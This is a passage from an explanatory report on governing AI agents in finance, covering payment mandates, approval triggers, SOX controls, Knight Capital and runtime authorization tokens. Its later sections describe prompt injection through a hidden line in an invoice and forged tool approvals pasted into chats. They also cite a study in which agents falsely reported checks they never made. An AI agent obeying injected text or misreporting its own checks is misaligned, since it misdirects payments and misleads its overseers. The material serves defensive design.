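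Like the draft, the final practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. They address financial institutions, so they would apply to the manufacturer's bank rather than to the manufacturer. Firms that follow them must still comply with local law. The industry responded warmly to the draft. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, welcomed the FSB's leadership. Endorsing voluntary practices commits a firm to fairly little. Still, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, expected the practices to influence supervisors, and advised firms to compare their own governance with them and keep a central AI inventory.

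The US Treasury published a more detailed framework in February 2026. It adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI risk framework to financial services and is also voluntary. Hopper, who writes for finance executives and was promoting a book on the subject, counts 230 control objectives in it. A control objective is a result that a control should achieve, such as preventing an unauthorised payment, and the firm chooses how to achieve it.

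Hopper thinks the Treasury and Singapore's central bank drew the same boundary around what finance agents may do alone, and takes the agreement as a sign that the boundary is "structural". That may be so, but they could also agree because regulators read each other's papers and consult many of the same banks. Even if staff work through a list of 230 objectives for each agent, they can still miss that the agents' combined limits exceed what the board accepted.

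### Internal control over financial reporting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies including Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires management at companies with shares listed in the United States to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

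Management needs a recognised framework to judge its controls against, and most US companies use COSO's. The framework has five components, all of which apply to the manufacturer's agent:

- The control environment includes whether the chief financial officer backs a clerk who stops the agent during a busy week.
- Risk assessment means working out how the agent could distort the accounts, for example by recording one invoice twice or putting a December cost into January.
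- Control activities include payment limits, approvals and the monthly comparison of bank statements with the ledger.
- Information and communication covers whether the approver's screen shows that a supplier's bank details have changed.
- Monitoring activities check whether all of this still works, especially after somebody changes the agent.

Under COSO's framework, a company's internal control is effective only if all five components are present, functioning and working together. A company that sets strict payment limits but has nobody to check them therefore does not have effective internal control.

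Management normally starts its assessment with the accounts and disclosures where a serious error could arise. It identifies the controls that address those risks, tests whether they are well designed and whether staff and systems follow them, and then judges how serious any faults are. The most serious kind is a "material weakness", a fault that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material error in its financial statements. If even one material weakness exists at year-end, management cannot conclude that the company's controls are effective.

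Whether an agent falls within section 404 depends on its work. An agent that drafts agendas for investor meetings falls outside it, but the criteria in Uniqus' guide suggest that one that records expenses falls within it. The answer is less obvious for an agent that only prepares a reconciliation for a controller to review. If the controller relies on the agent to find the differences, an error by the agent can pass straight into the accounts.

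A payment agent can fall within section 404 even if it never writes an accounting entry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, defines internal control over financial reporting to include controls that give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only with management's authorisation. The definition also covers the prevention or timely detection of unauthorised uses of assets that could materially affect the accounts.

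If the manufacturer were listed in the United States, the EUR 480,000 loss might be too small to matter to its financial statements. Management would still have to consider how large an error the same fault could have allowed. An agent that can send out EUR 10 million a day makes the fault much more serious, unless another control would catch the problem soon enough.

An agent can also serve as a control, for instance by comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Auditors can often test conventional software once, then rely on evidence that nobody has changed it. An AI model may give different answers to the same invoice, and its behaviour may shift with a new model version or a reworded instruction, so a successful test in March is weaker evidence that the control works in December. The FSB suggested that firms track versions of the instructions they give to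 generative AI and remain able to return to an earlier configuration. Those records would also help management show which version of the agent it tested.

Hopper argues that segregation of duties is the first control to break when an agent takes on several steps. When four employees separately process an invoice, code it to an account, route it for payment and approve it, the handovers are visible. One agent doing all four steps may look efficient until an auditor asks who reviewed what.

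Section 404 covers only the reliability of financial reports, though, so a lending agent could treat applicants unfairly while the lender's accounts remain accurate. It also requires reasonable assurance rather than certainty, and management's formal conclusion describes the controls on a single date at the end of the year.

### Knight Capital

Trading firms need controls that work much faster than an annual assessment. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than USD 460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The SEC described the incident in its order of 16 October 2013, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

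Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it was preparing the router for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it had moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, without retesting Power Peg afterwards.

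A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that the customers' orders had been filled.

The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about USD 3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about USD 3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

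Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

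The unwanted positions built up in an account that had a limit of USD 2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders, and the positions grew to more than three thousand times the limit. Staff relied on a monitoring screen that produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly USD 7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The FSB's June draft recommends that firms reassess their controls after near misses and incidents, and Knight's history is a good argument for including systems beyond the one that failed.

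The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in the first case brought under it. The SEC had adopted the rule in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges through the brokers' own connections with few checks. The rule requires a broker with market access to maintain controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. The broker must also review how well these controls work, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

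The rule also requires a broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may use software from an outside supplier, but it cannot let a customer control the financial limits on that customer's own orders. A narrow exception lets the broker providing access assign certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

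Knight was in breach because some of its controls were inadequate and others were missing, including any check that compared orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight agreed to pay USD 12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. Nobody at Knight had approved the harmful orders, but this did not help the firm, because the rule required controls that would stop such orders whether or not anybody had looked at them.

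The rule does not apply to the manufacturer's payments, but the same design would suit them. The agent's payment cap should sit in a system that the agent cannot alter, and the treasury should be able to change the cap without asking the software's supplier. The manufacturer should also block further payments once they reach its EUR 1 million daily total. A dashboard that only turned red at that point would let payments continue, which was roughly Knight's weakness.

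### Whether individuals can hide behind the institution

The SEC's order named Knight and no individual. Shareholders bore the trading loss and, indirectly, the penalty, although few of them could have known details of the company's systems, such as its use of eight servers. A critic could reasonably conclude that holding an institution accountable amounts to holding nobody accountable.

Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands", a phrase he takes from the political scientist Dennis Thompson. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that an outsider struggles to identify who was responsible for the outcome. Committees make the problem worse because, if eight executives approve an agent's operating policy, each can say they relied on the other seven, and the risk officer can say the committee decided.

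But looking for one culprit can easily lead to blaming the wrong one. The technician who missed a server was closest to Knight's loss, but people make that kind of mistake, and Knight's managers had not required a second check. Dismissing the technician would not have made the next deployment any safer. Only the institution could change the procedure, connect the limit and pay the penalty.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of holding only the institution accountable. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its trading loss, and the prospect of losing hundreds of millions had not led anyone to connect a USD 2 million limit to the order system. Some people at Knight had the power to connect it. An investigator could ask who was in charge of deployment procedures, who set the limit on the account, and who decided to treat the loss in 2011 as a problem with one system.

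The records in the chain from the board to the agent make such questions easier to answer. If a control fails, its owner can explain why. If nobody built the control, the questions should go to whoever had the authority to require it, or to the board if no manager had that authority. The FSB included how accountability is allocated among the details that firms can record for each use of AI. Some financial rules go further and require executives to certify controls personally.

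A company can still misuse its inventory of AI agents by naming an owner who has no power over the agent. COSO advises that a tool's owner should have the authority to make changes, which would rule out the most convenient scapegoats. If a payables clerk is listed as an agent's owner but cannot lower its limit or switch it off, the head of payables should have to explain why the clerk was named.

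## Which actions a named finance role must authorize

The manufacturer's payables agent can pay a EUR 9,000 invoice overnight without individual approval, while the EUR 480,000 payment has to wait for the group treasurer's approval. Both payments are consequential because the manufacturer may never get the money back, so both need a named person's authority. That person can approve the payment itself or approve in advance the limits within which the agent pays. The institution has to decide which actions are serious enough for someone to examine individually.

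### Deciding which actions need individual approval

The payment amount is the obvious criterion to start with because a payment system can easily test it. Suppose the manufacturer makes 2,000 payments a month, and 1,900 are for EUR 10,000 or less. With a limit of EUR 10,000, staff examine the other 100. Lowering the limit to EUR 2,000 might leave them with 800, and each would get less attention. Setting the limit is therefore partly a decision about how to use the approvers' time.

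Whether an action needs authorization also depends on how easily it can be reversed. The treasury can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow, but an instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a fraudster can move the money on before anybody asks for it back. A company can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. If the manufacturer held the agent's overnight payments until nine in the morning, staff would have a chance to cancel a bad one. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

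Even a tiny payment can warrant a check if something about it is new. The manufacturer requires a call to the supplier after any change of bank details, whatever the payment amount. If the agent paid EUR 300 to the new account without that call, the account would have a payment history, and a later payment of EUR 480,000 would look less unusual.

The amount of money involved can be a poor guide to how much a decision affects a customer. Refusing someone a EUR 2,000 loan moves no money, but it may stop them repairing the car they need for work. A lender that copied the manufacturer's limits would send large loans to a person and let its agent refuse small ones, whose applicants may have the fewest alternatives. The lender could instead let the agent approve straightforward applications and send every refusal to a loan officer.

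An accounting entry can also matter without moving money. If an agent shifts a EUR 200,000 cost from December to January, an accountant can easily reverse the entry until the company publishes its results. The finance department might reasonably require approval for smaller entries in the last week of the year than in May.

It is safer to send an action to a person if any one of these tests flags it than to combine the tests into a single risk score. In a combined score, a long relationship with a supplier might offset a suspicious change of account.

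In its final guidance, the FSB tells firms to set risk-based triggers for approval, and the FCA also expects escalation triggers, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms still have to choose the triggers, and because their size and risks differ, a single amount for everyone would make little sense. Each trigger has to be something a system or a person can test, such as "any payment to an account whose details changed in the last 30 days." A rule that "unusual payments need approval" leaves somebody to guess what is unusual.

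### Four levels of authority in lending and payments

The four levels in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* describe how much work an institution hands over to AI agents. The paper applies them to areas including lending, trading and settlement between agents. It does not cover supplier payments, but the levels can be applied there fairly easily.

| Level | Lending agent | Payables agent | Who authorizes the result |
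|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | Matches the invoice with the purchase order | The employee who decides on the loan or payment |
| Recommend | Recommends loan terms | Proposes paying the invoice | The employee who accepts the proposal and carries it out |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | Sends a payment that a person has approved | The named approver |
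| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Pays within its limits | Whoever granted the mandate |

A person makes the decision at both of the middle levels. But an agent that acts with approval already has access to send the money, so a fault in the approval step can let a payment go through. If the agent only recommends, an employee must enter the payment, which is slower but gives someone another chance to notice a mistake.

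The label on a level can also be misleading. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank that follows its agent's recommendation almost every time may struggle to argue that its loan officers make the decisions.

Small technical changes matter most where nobody reviews the result. In one of the paper's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the earlier refusal. A lender could let its agent decide clear cases and have a person decide those close to the threshold.

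*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* treats the evidence an institution keeps as a limit on how much authority it can defend. It defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision, which in simplified form is:

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence available)

More authority calls for more evidence, so a bank that moves its agent from recommending loans to deciding them, but keeps the same records, can create a gap between the evidence it needs and the evidence it has, even if the agent's decisions are as good as before. The measure does not cover whether a decision was right or fair, and a bank could have perfect records of a discriminatory refusal.

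An institution should assign these levels to kinds of action rather than to a whole agent. The manufacturer's agent, which already has two levels for payments, might be allowed only to recommend changes to supplier records. After an incident, the manufacturer could require approval for every payment until staff understand the cause.

### Singapore's SAFR framework and the FSB's triggers

A company usually chooses a level before it knows the details of a particular payment. SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) adds a decision about each action just before it takes effect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published the framework with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit,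 and not at agents that only make recommendations.

According to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* (2026), the SAFR paper argues that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. The framework has categories such as payments and treasury, but it ranks actions by risk through a check on each action. As summarised in Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the check compares a proposed action with controls that include the user's mandate and can lead to one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.

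At the manufacturer, a EUR 9,000 invoice from a regular supplier would fall under "auto-execute", and the EUR 480,000 payment under "escalate". A payment to a company on a sanctions list would fall under "deny", and the group treasurer should not be able to approve it. "Observe" presumably means the action goes ahead while a person or system monitors it.

The FSB's triggers cover only one of these choices, when to escalate. Its June draft separately suggested prohibiting some actions, so the two approaches are more similar than their terminology implies. SAFR is more specific about the moment of decision, while the FSB covers the board and the rest of the organisation in more detail. Neither is binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate future ones.

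According to 香港01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls that match an application's permissions and potential impact, without requiring human approval of every output or action.

Financial firms have made a similar argument. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants in late-2025 discussions with banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They thought agents had made it harder to keep a "human in the loop". These firms have an obvious interest in fewer approvals, but a treasury manager who had to approve all 2,000 of the manufacturer's monthly payments would probably read few of them closely.

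Another tool is a predefined "circuit breaker", which stops a system when it meets a set condition. Members of a Bank of England advisory group suggested circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An approval trigger would hold one suspicious payment for the group treasurer, whereas a circuit breaker, such as a block at the board's daily total, would stop all the agent's payments.

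### Who authorized a payment that nobody saw

If the agent pays a supplier EUR 9,000 at three in the morning, the head of payables authorized that payment by granting the mandate that covers it, even though the agent chose the time. The chief financial officer's delegation schedule allowed the head of payables to grant that mandate.

Financial firms used this kind of authority long before AI. A bank gives a trader limits rather than approving every trade. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a November 2026 speech by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall said that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that the delegate's aims will differ from those of whoever gave the instructions.

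A mandate authorizes only the actions within its limits. If the agent sends EUR 9,000 to an employee when its mandate covers only suppliers, nobody at the manufacturer authorized the payment, but the manufacturer may still have to answer for it to outsiders. In October 2026, four UK regulators said in a joint statement on personal AI agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibilities of the organisation that deploys it.

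Approving a mandate requires a different kind of judgement from approving a payment. The group treasurer can check the supplier, invoice and bank account before releasing EUR 480,000, but the head of payables has to approve a mandate before the payments under it exist. The head of payables therefore needs to estimate how much the agent could lose while staying within its limits. Even with the board's cap of EUR 1 million a day, an agent that went wrong on a Saturday morning could pay out EUR 2 million by the end of Sunday.

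That is more than four times the amount at which a payment needs the group treasurer's approval, yet the manufacturer's rules allow a less senior manager to grant the mandate. Under a better policy, the approver would depend on the total that a mandate could release before anyone was likely to notice. A mandate of this size would then need approval from the group treasurer or someone more senior.

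A standing mandate can also become outdated. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* recommends renewing authorization whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the institution keeps changes materially. An outside provider can update a model without the company changing anything. The FCA likewise says agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers.

But if the head of payables had to sign a new mandate after every minor update, the signature would soon become a formality. Instead, the manufacturer could test each new version on a fixed set of old invoices, including some forged ones. The mandate would continue if the new version handled them as well as the old one; otherwise, the agent would need approval for every payment until somebody had reviewed the new version.

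The group treasurer must authorize the EUR 480,000 invoice if the agent pays it in a single payment. If the agent splits it into 48 payments of EUR 10,000, the mandate appears to cover each one, so the agent could pay the invoice without the treasurer's approval. The rule on changed bank details should stop the first payment. If that check fails, the daily payee limit stops the agent after five payments.

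The sixth payment now needs a person's approval. If the system routes the request by amount alone, it will go to a treasury manager, who will see a routine payment of EUR 10,000. The system should route it by the invoice behind the payment, so that it goes to the group treasurer. It also has to stop the agent from resuming the payments the next morning, when the daily total resets to zero.

Applying the single-payment limit to invoices rather than transfers would have prevented all 48 payments. A fraudster could get around this by submitting 48 small invoices, so the manufacturer would still need its daily limit.

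### Maker-checker control with an agent as the maker

Many finance departments apply segregation of duties by having a "maker" prepare a payment and a "checker" approve it. When the manufacturer's agent prepares the EUR 480,000 payment, the agent is the maker and the group treasurer is the checker.

This arrangement can hide that one employee is doing both jobs. Suppose a payables clerk tells the agent which invoices to pay and then approves the payments it prepares. The log will show two identities, but only one person was involved. The manufacturer should treat anyone who instructs the agent as a maker and bar that person from checking the agent's payments.

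A second agent could do some of the checking, such as comparing every invoice with the delivery record, which a busy employee would not do. But if both agents rely on the same forged email, both may accept the criminal's bank details. Using a different model may not solve this. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium noted that shared weaknesses can cause related failures even when the models differ. The group treasurer's approval should therefore rest partly on evidence that neither agent supplied, such as the call to the supplier.

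Agents also prepare work faster than people can check it. If an agent queues 600 payments and a treasury manager spends four minutes on each, checking them takes 40 hours. The manager will be tempted to approve the whole batch with one click. That click is closer to granting a mandate than to approving individual payments, because the manager has not read them. The company would do better to grant a mandate openly, with proper limits, and keep individual approval for the payments the manager has time to read.

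### Why authority belongs to a role and a named person holds it

The manufacturer's policy gives the power to approve EUR 480,000 to whoever is group treasurer. The company does not have to rewrite the policy when someone leaves, and the limit depends on the job rather than on the chief financial officer's opinion of a particular employee. But anyone who later has questions about a phone call needs to know whom to ask. The record of an approval therefore needs to show the role, the person who held it that day and the date their authority began, which is impossible if staff share a login called "Treasury".

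Suppose the group treasurer is on a ten-hour flight when the EUR 480,000 payment comes up, and the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. The payment can wait, or it can go to the chief financial officer or to a deputy whom the company appointed in writing, with a limit and an end date. The treasurer should not share a password with a colleague, and the agent should not treat a few hours of silence as consent. A deputy who approves the payment is accountable for that decision, and the treasurer is accountable for briefing the deputy properly. A treasury manager acting as deputy still may not check a payment that they told the agent to prepare.

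A change of jobs creates a longer gap, because a new head of payables may not know about every mandate the previous one owned. The company could make each mandate lapse 30 days after its owner leaves unless the successor reviews and renews it. Somebody has to own the mandates during those 30 days, and the chief financial officer is the simplest choice. The successor is accountable for leaving a bad limit in place after taking over, but not for the predecessor's decisions.

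A conflict of interest can disqualify someone who has formal authority. If the group treasurer's brother owns the supplier, another person must approve the payment. A system can redirect the request only if the company keeps a current record of such interests. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing invoices quickly also has a reason to ask for generous limits, so the risk function should review the mandate first.

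Seniority can cause a similar problem. If the chief financial officer tells the agent to make a payment and the group treasurer has to check it, the treasurer may find it hard to refuse their own boss. The manufacturer could have the chief executive check such payments instead.

### How firms use agents now

UK financial firms report giving their agents little authority. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published by the Bank of England on 26 October 2026, presents the fourth AI survey by the Bank and the FCA. According to The Legal 500, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

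Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. Most of these firms' agents are therefore at the "assist" and "recommend" levels. The manufacturer's agent, which pays small invoices on its own, would have more authority than most of them.

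The sample is small, and the data is self-reported. The results represent only the firms that took part, not the whole UK sector, and The Legal 500 advises caution in comparing them with the 2024 survey because the respondents and questions changed. The percentage of firms using agents is also a poor guide to the number of agents. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems in the survey, so a policy change at one of them could matter more than changes at dozens of smaller firms.

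JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater appear to be just as cautious about trading. They do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. 香港01 reports that 30% used agents and a further 25% were running pilots. These figures don't establish that Hong Kong is far behind the UK, because the two surveys covered different kinds of firm and may have counted different things as agents.

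EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found much more delegation. In its survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. But the sample extends far beyond regulated finance, and EY advises companies on AI. An agent that initiates a transaction may also be only the maker, with a person still approving the payment. For banks and insurers, the UK survey is the better guide, despite its size.

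EY's figures on control are more worrying. Nearly all the organisations had dealt with at least one problem or near miss involving an agent in the past year, although the survey did not measure severity and included errors blocked in time. Only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. At the others, a manager who withdrew an agent's mandate to make payments could not be sure that the payments would stop immediately.

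## How authority is checked before an agent's action takes effect

The system that enforces an agent's mandate has to check each payment after the agent proposes it but before the bank receives the instruction.

### Why an instruction in a prompt does not secure a limit

Writing "never pay more than EUR 10,000 without approval" in the prompt, the agent's written instructions, is the easiest way to limit the manufacturer's payables agent, but a criminal could bypass it. The agent would probably comply most of the time. However, a language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A criminal could hide a line in an invoice stating that the limit no longer applies, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent also holds the login to the payment system, it could then make the payment without any further check.

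The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards prompt injection as a risk that companies can reduce but not remove. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which criminals type database commands into a web form. Developers can block SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, the NCSC thinks prompt injection is closer to a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate powers. The Record reports that the usual fixes for that problem do not work on language models either.

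The NCSC advises companies to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. At the manufacturer, the attacker could make any payment the agent's login permits, even one the agent's prompt forbids. The NCSC recommends restricting what the system can do with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often deception leads agents with payment tools to give away money or passwords. A language model played the attacker, posing as a relative, a colleague or an official in simulated apps. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attacks succeeded against all 11 models, at rates from 16.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 to 84.3% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Adding safety instructions to the prompt of an older model, GPT-5.4, cut the rate from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when the attacker also used prompt injection, the rate was 45.0% even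 with those instructions.

The manufacturer's rule about phoning the supplier would be especially weak if it were written only as a prompt instruction. The agents in this test, which were personal assistants, verified on average only about one in seven of the claims they could have checked. Some also reported things they had not done, such as calling the police. With safety instructions, the model GLM-5 resisted more attacks but made more of these false reports, 221 compared with 187 without the instructions. A payables agent might write "supplier called, details confirmed" when nobody had called. These results may not apply to a payables department, but a company should not accept an agent's own report as evidence of a check.

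The alternative is to take payment credentials away from the agent. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a design in which the model never holds these credentials and can only make proposals, and the payment system sends money only with a permit from a separate control. GOLDAi, a company developing such a control, made a similar case in its response to the FSB's consultation, warning that a bank's authority could otherwise come to depend on how a model behaves. GOLDAi has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument is consistent with the NCSC's advice.

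### A proposal that software can check

Gong, Samawi and Medda call their version of this idea Authority–Inference Separation. Inference is how a model produces an output, such as a proposed payment, and the authority to act on that output has to come from somewhere else.

Gong and colleagues point out that access rights and segregation of duties do not tie an approval to the exact amount and bank account that eventually reach the bank. They therefore require the agent to submit a "financial action intent", a form with a fixed place for each piece of information, so that software can check it without having to interpret the agent's prose. For the EUR 480,000 payment, it might look like this:

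| Part of the intent | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and mandate | Payables agent 01, under version 3 of the supplier payments mandate | Identifies the agent and its grant of authority |
| Accountability | The head of payables, who owns the mandate, and the next review date | Identifies who answers for the mandate |
| Risk appetite and policy | The board's daily total and version 12 of the payment policy | Links the payment to the rules in force |
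| Action | Pay EUR 480,000 by bank transfer to the supplier's account ending 4417 | States exactly what will happen |
| Constraints and approvals | Requires the group treasurer's approval and expires at 17:00 | States the conditions for payment |
| Inputs and reasoning | The invoice, the model version and the agent's explanation | Helps staff investigate later |
| Decision and integrity | Checks passed or failed, and a reason code | Records how the control system decided |

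The agent's explanation is part of the record but does not authorize the payment. Even if the agent argues persuasively that a supplier is impatient, the control system still checks for the group treasurer's approval.

### The decision and the single-use token

The control system consists of conventional software that gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. Gong and colleagues write its decision as:

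C(I, G, A, Pᵥ, Q, Sₜ, H) ∈ {(τ, r), (⊥, r)}

C is the decision function, and the symbols in the first set of brackets are its inputs:

- I is the financial action intent.
- G links the payment to the agent's registered identity, the accountable owner, the approval of the mandate and the institution's risk appetite.
- A is the active mandate.
- Pᵥ is the set of policies, in version v.
- Q is a record of the quality of the information the agent used.
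- Sₜ is the relevant state at time t, such as how much the agent has already paid that day.
- H is any human approval the payment requires.

The function returns either τ, a token that permits the payment, or ⊥, a denial. It also returns r, a reason code such as "group treasurer's approval missing". The code explains why the system allowed or blocked the action, but a person refused a loan, for example, may also have a right to the reasons for the credit decision itself.

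If the control system cannot verify something important, for example because the approval database is down, it must refuse the payment or send it to a person. An outage on the day the manufacturer pays its suppliers could therefore stop all of those payments. Gong and colleagues want institutions to plan a manual route in advance, with its own approvers and records, so that staff do not have to improvise one.

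The token is an electronic permit signed by the control system. It contains a "hash" of the intent, a short fingerprint that software calculates from its contents. Changing one digit of the bank account number produces a different fingerprint. The token also contains an expiry time and a "nonce", a number that the system accepts only once. The software that passes payments to the bank checks all of these again before sending anything:

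Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and Unused(n) = 1

Here 1 means yes. Execute(I, t) is whether intent I goes through at time t. Verify checks that the token is genuine, h(I) is the fingerprint of the intent, and Bind checks that this fingerprint matches the one in the token. The expiry time is t_exp, and n is the token's nonce. After a payment goes through, the system marks the nonce as used:

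Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇒ Used(n) ← 1

The arrow on the right means "becomes". The software must accept the payment and mark the nonce in one indivisible step, or two copies of the token arriving together might both pass.

Suppose the group treasurer approves the EUR 480,000 payment at 10:02, and the control system issues a token that expires at 10:17. At 10:05 an intruder in the payment queue changes the recipient from the supplier's account ending 4417 to one ending 9920. The token is still genuine, unexpired and unused, but the altered payment has a different fingerprint from the approved one, so Bind returns 0 and the payment does not go through. A system that had recorded only "invoice approved" might have sent the money to the intruder.

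This works only if every payment passes through the check. If the payables agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can pay without a token. Gong and colleagues write that "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass." The manufacturer also has to control who can change the checking software and who holds the key that signs tokens, because anyone with that key could issue their own tokens.

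### The prototype test

Gong and colleagues' test used 48 constructed cases, 12 each in treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Split evenly across the four areas were eight valid actions, 36 attacks on authorization and four cases in which the institution paid for a service that never arrived.

Gong and colleagues compared the separated design with two others. The "direct agent" could make payments without an independent check. The "prompt policy" design checked payments in the software that coordinates the agent, but it used no token and did not check again before payment.

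| Design | Attacks accepted | Valid cases accepted | Reused permissions accepted | Changed recipients or payment routes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt policy | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Separated design | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

The prompt policy design blocked four kinds of attack in all four areas: excessive amounts, prohibited assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It accepted outdated policies, injected instructions, changed recipients, changed payment routes and reused permissions. Most of these failures follow directly from how it was built. For example, it cannot stop someone from reusing a permission because it does not track which ones have already been used.

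The separated design also handled the delivery failures better. It kept all four transactions open for staff to resolve, while the other two designs marked them as complete once the money had been sent.

The prototype's code did what its designers intended in these cases, which is useful but fairly limited evidence. The test used no live language model, so it did not measure how often a real agent would attempt a bad payment. The authors wrote both of the weaker designs themselves, and a company could build a stronger prompt-based control. They did not test stolen signing keys, collusion between employees, a compromised control system or bad policies. Eight valid cases are too few to estimate how often the design would hold up legitimate payments.

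### Evidence from live models

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested a simpler check with live models, using software that checked each transfer against a written policy. In a public contest with USD 6,500 in prizes, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers in a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, with and without the software.

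The most informative results come from the three policy levels that allowed payments to only some recipients. At these levels, 140 of 76,842 runs without the check sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of the 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a successful payment to a permitted recipient, so the check was not simply blocking every payment.

In 112 of the 140 bad runs, the attacker had pasted in text that looked like a verification tool's approval of the recipient. Some models accepted it. The check compared the actual recipient with the approved list and did not use the conversation, so the forgery did not affect its result.

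The 140 failures came from only 24 of the contest's sessions, and 67 of them from a single session, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere. Five models made no forbidden payments even without the check. The count of zero failures is also less certain than the number of runs suggests, because many runs came from the same session. Counting by session, Uchibeke puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.38%. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has released most of the data so that others can recalculate the results.

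A check also enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Uchibeke's earlier paper, *Before the Tool Call* (2026), reports that participants in the same contest succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none under a policy that allowed no payments. A company that wants to pay its suppliers needs a policy between these two, and someone has to decide which accounts the agent may pay.

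### If the approved account already belongs to a criminal

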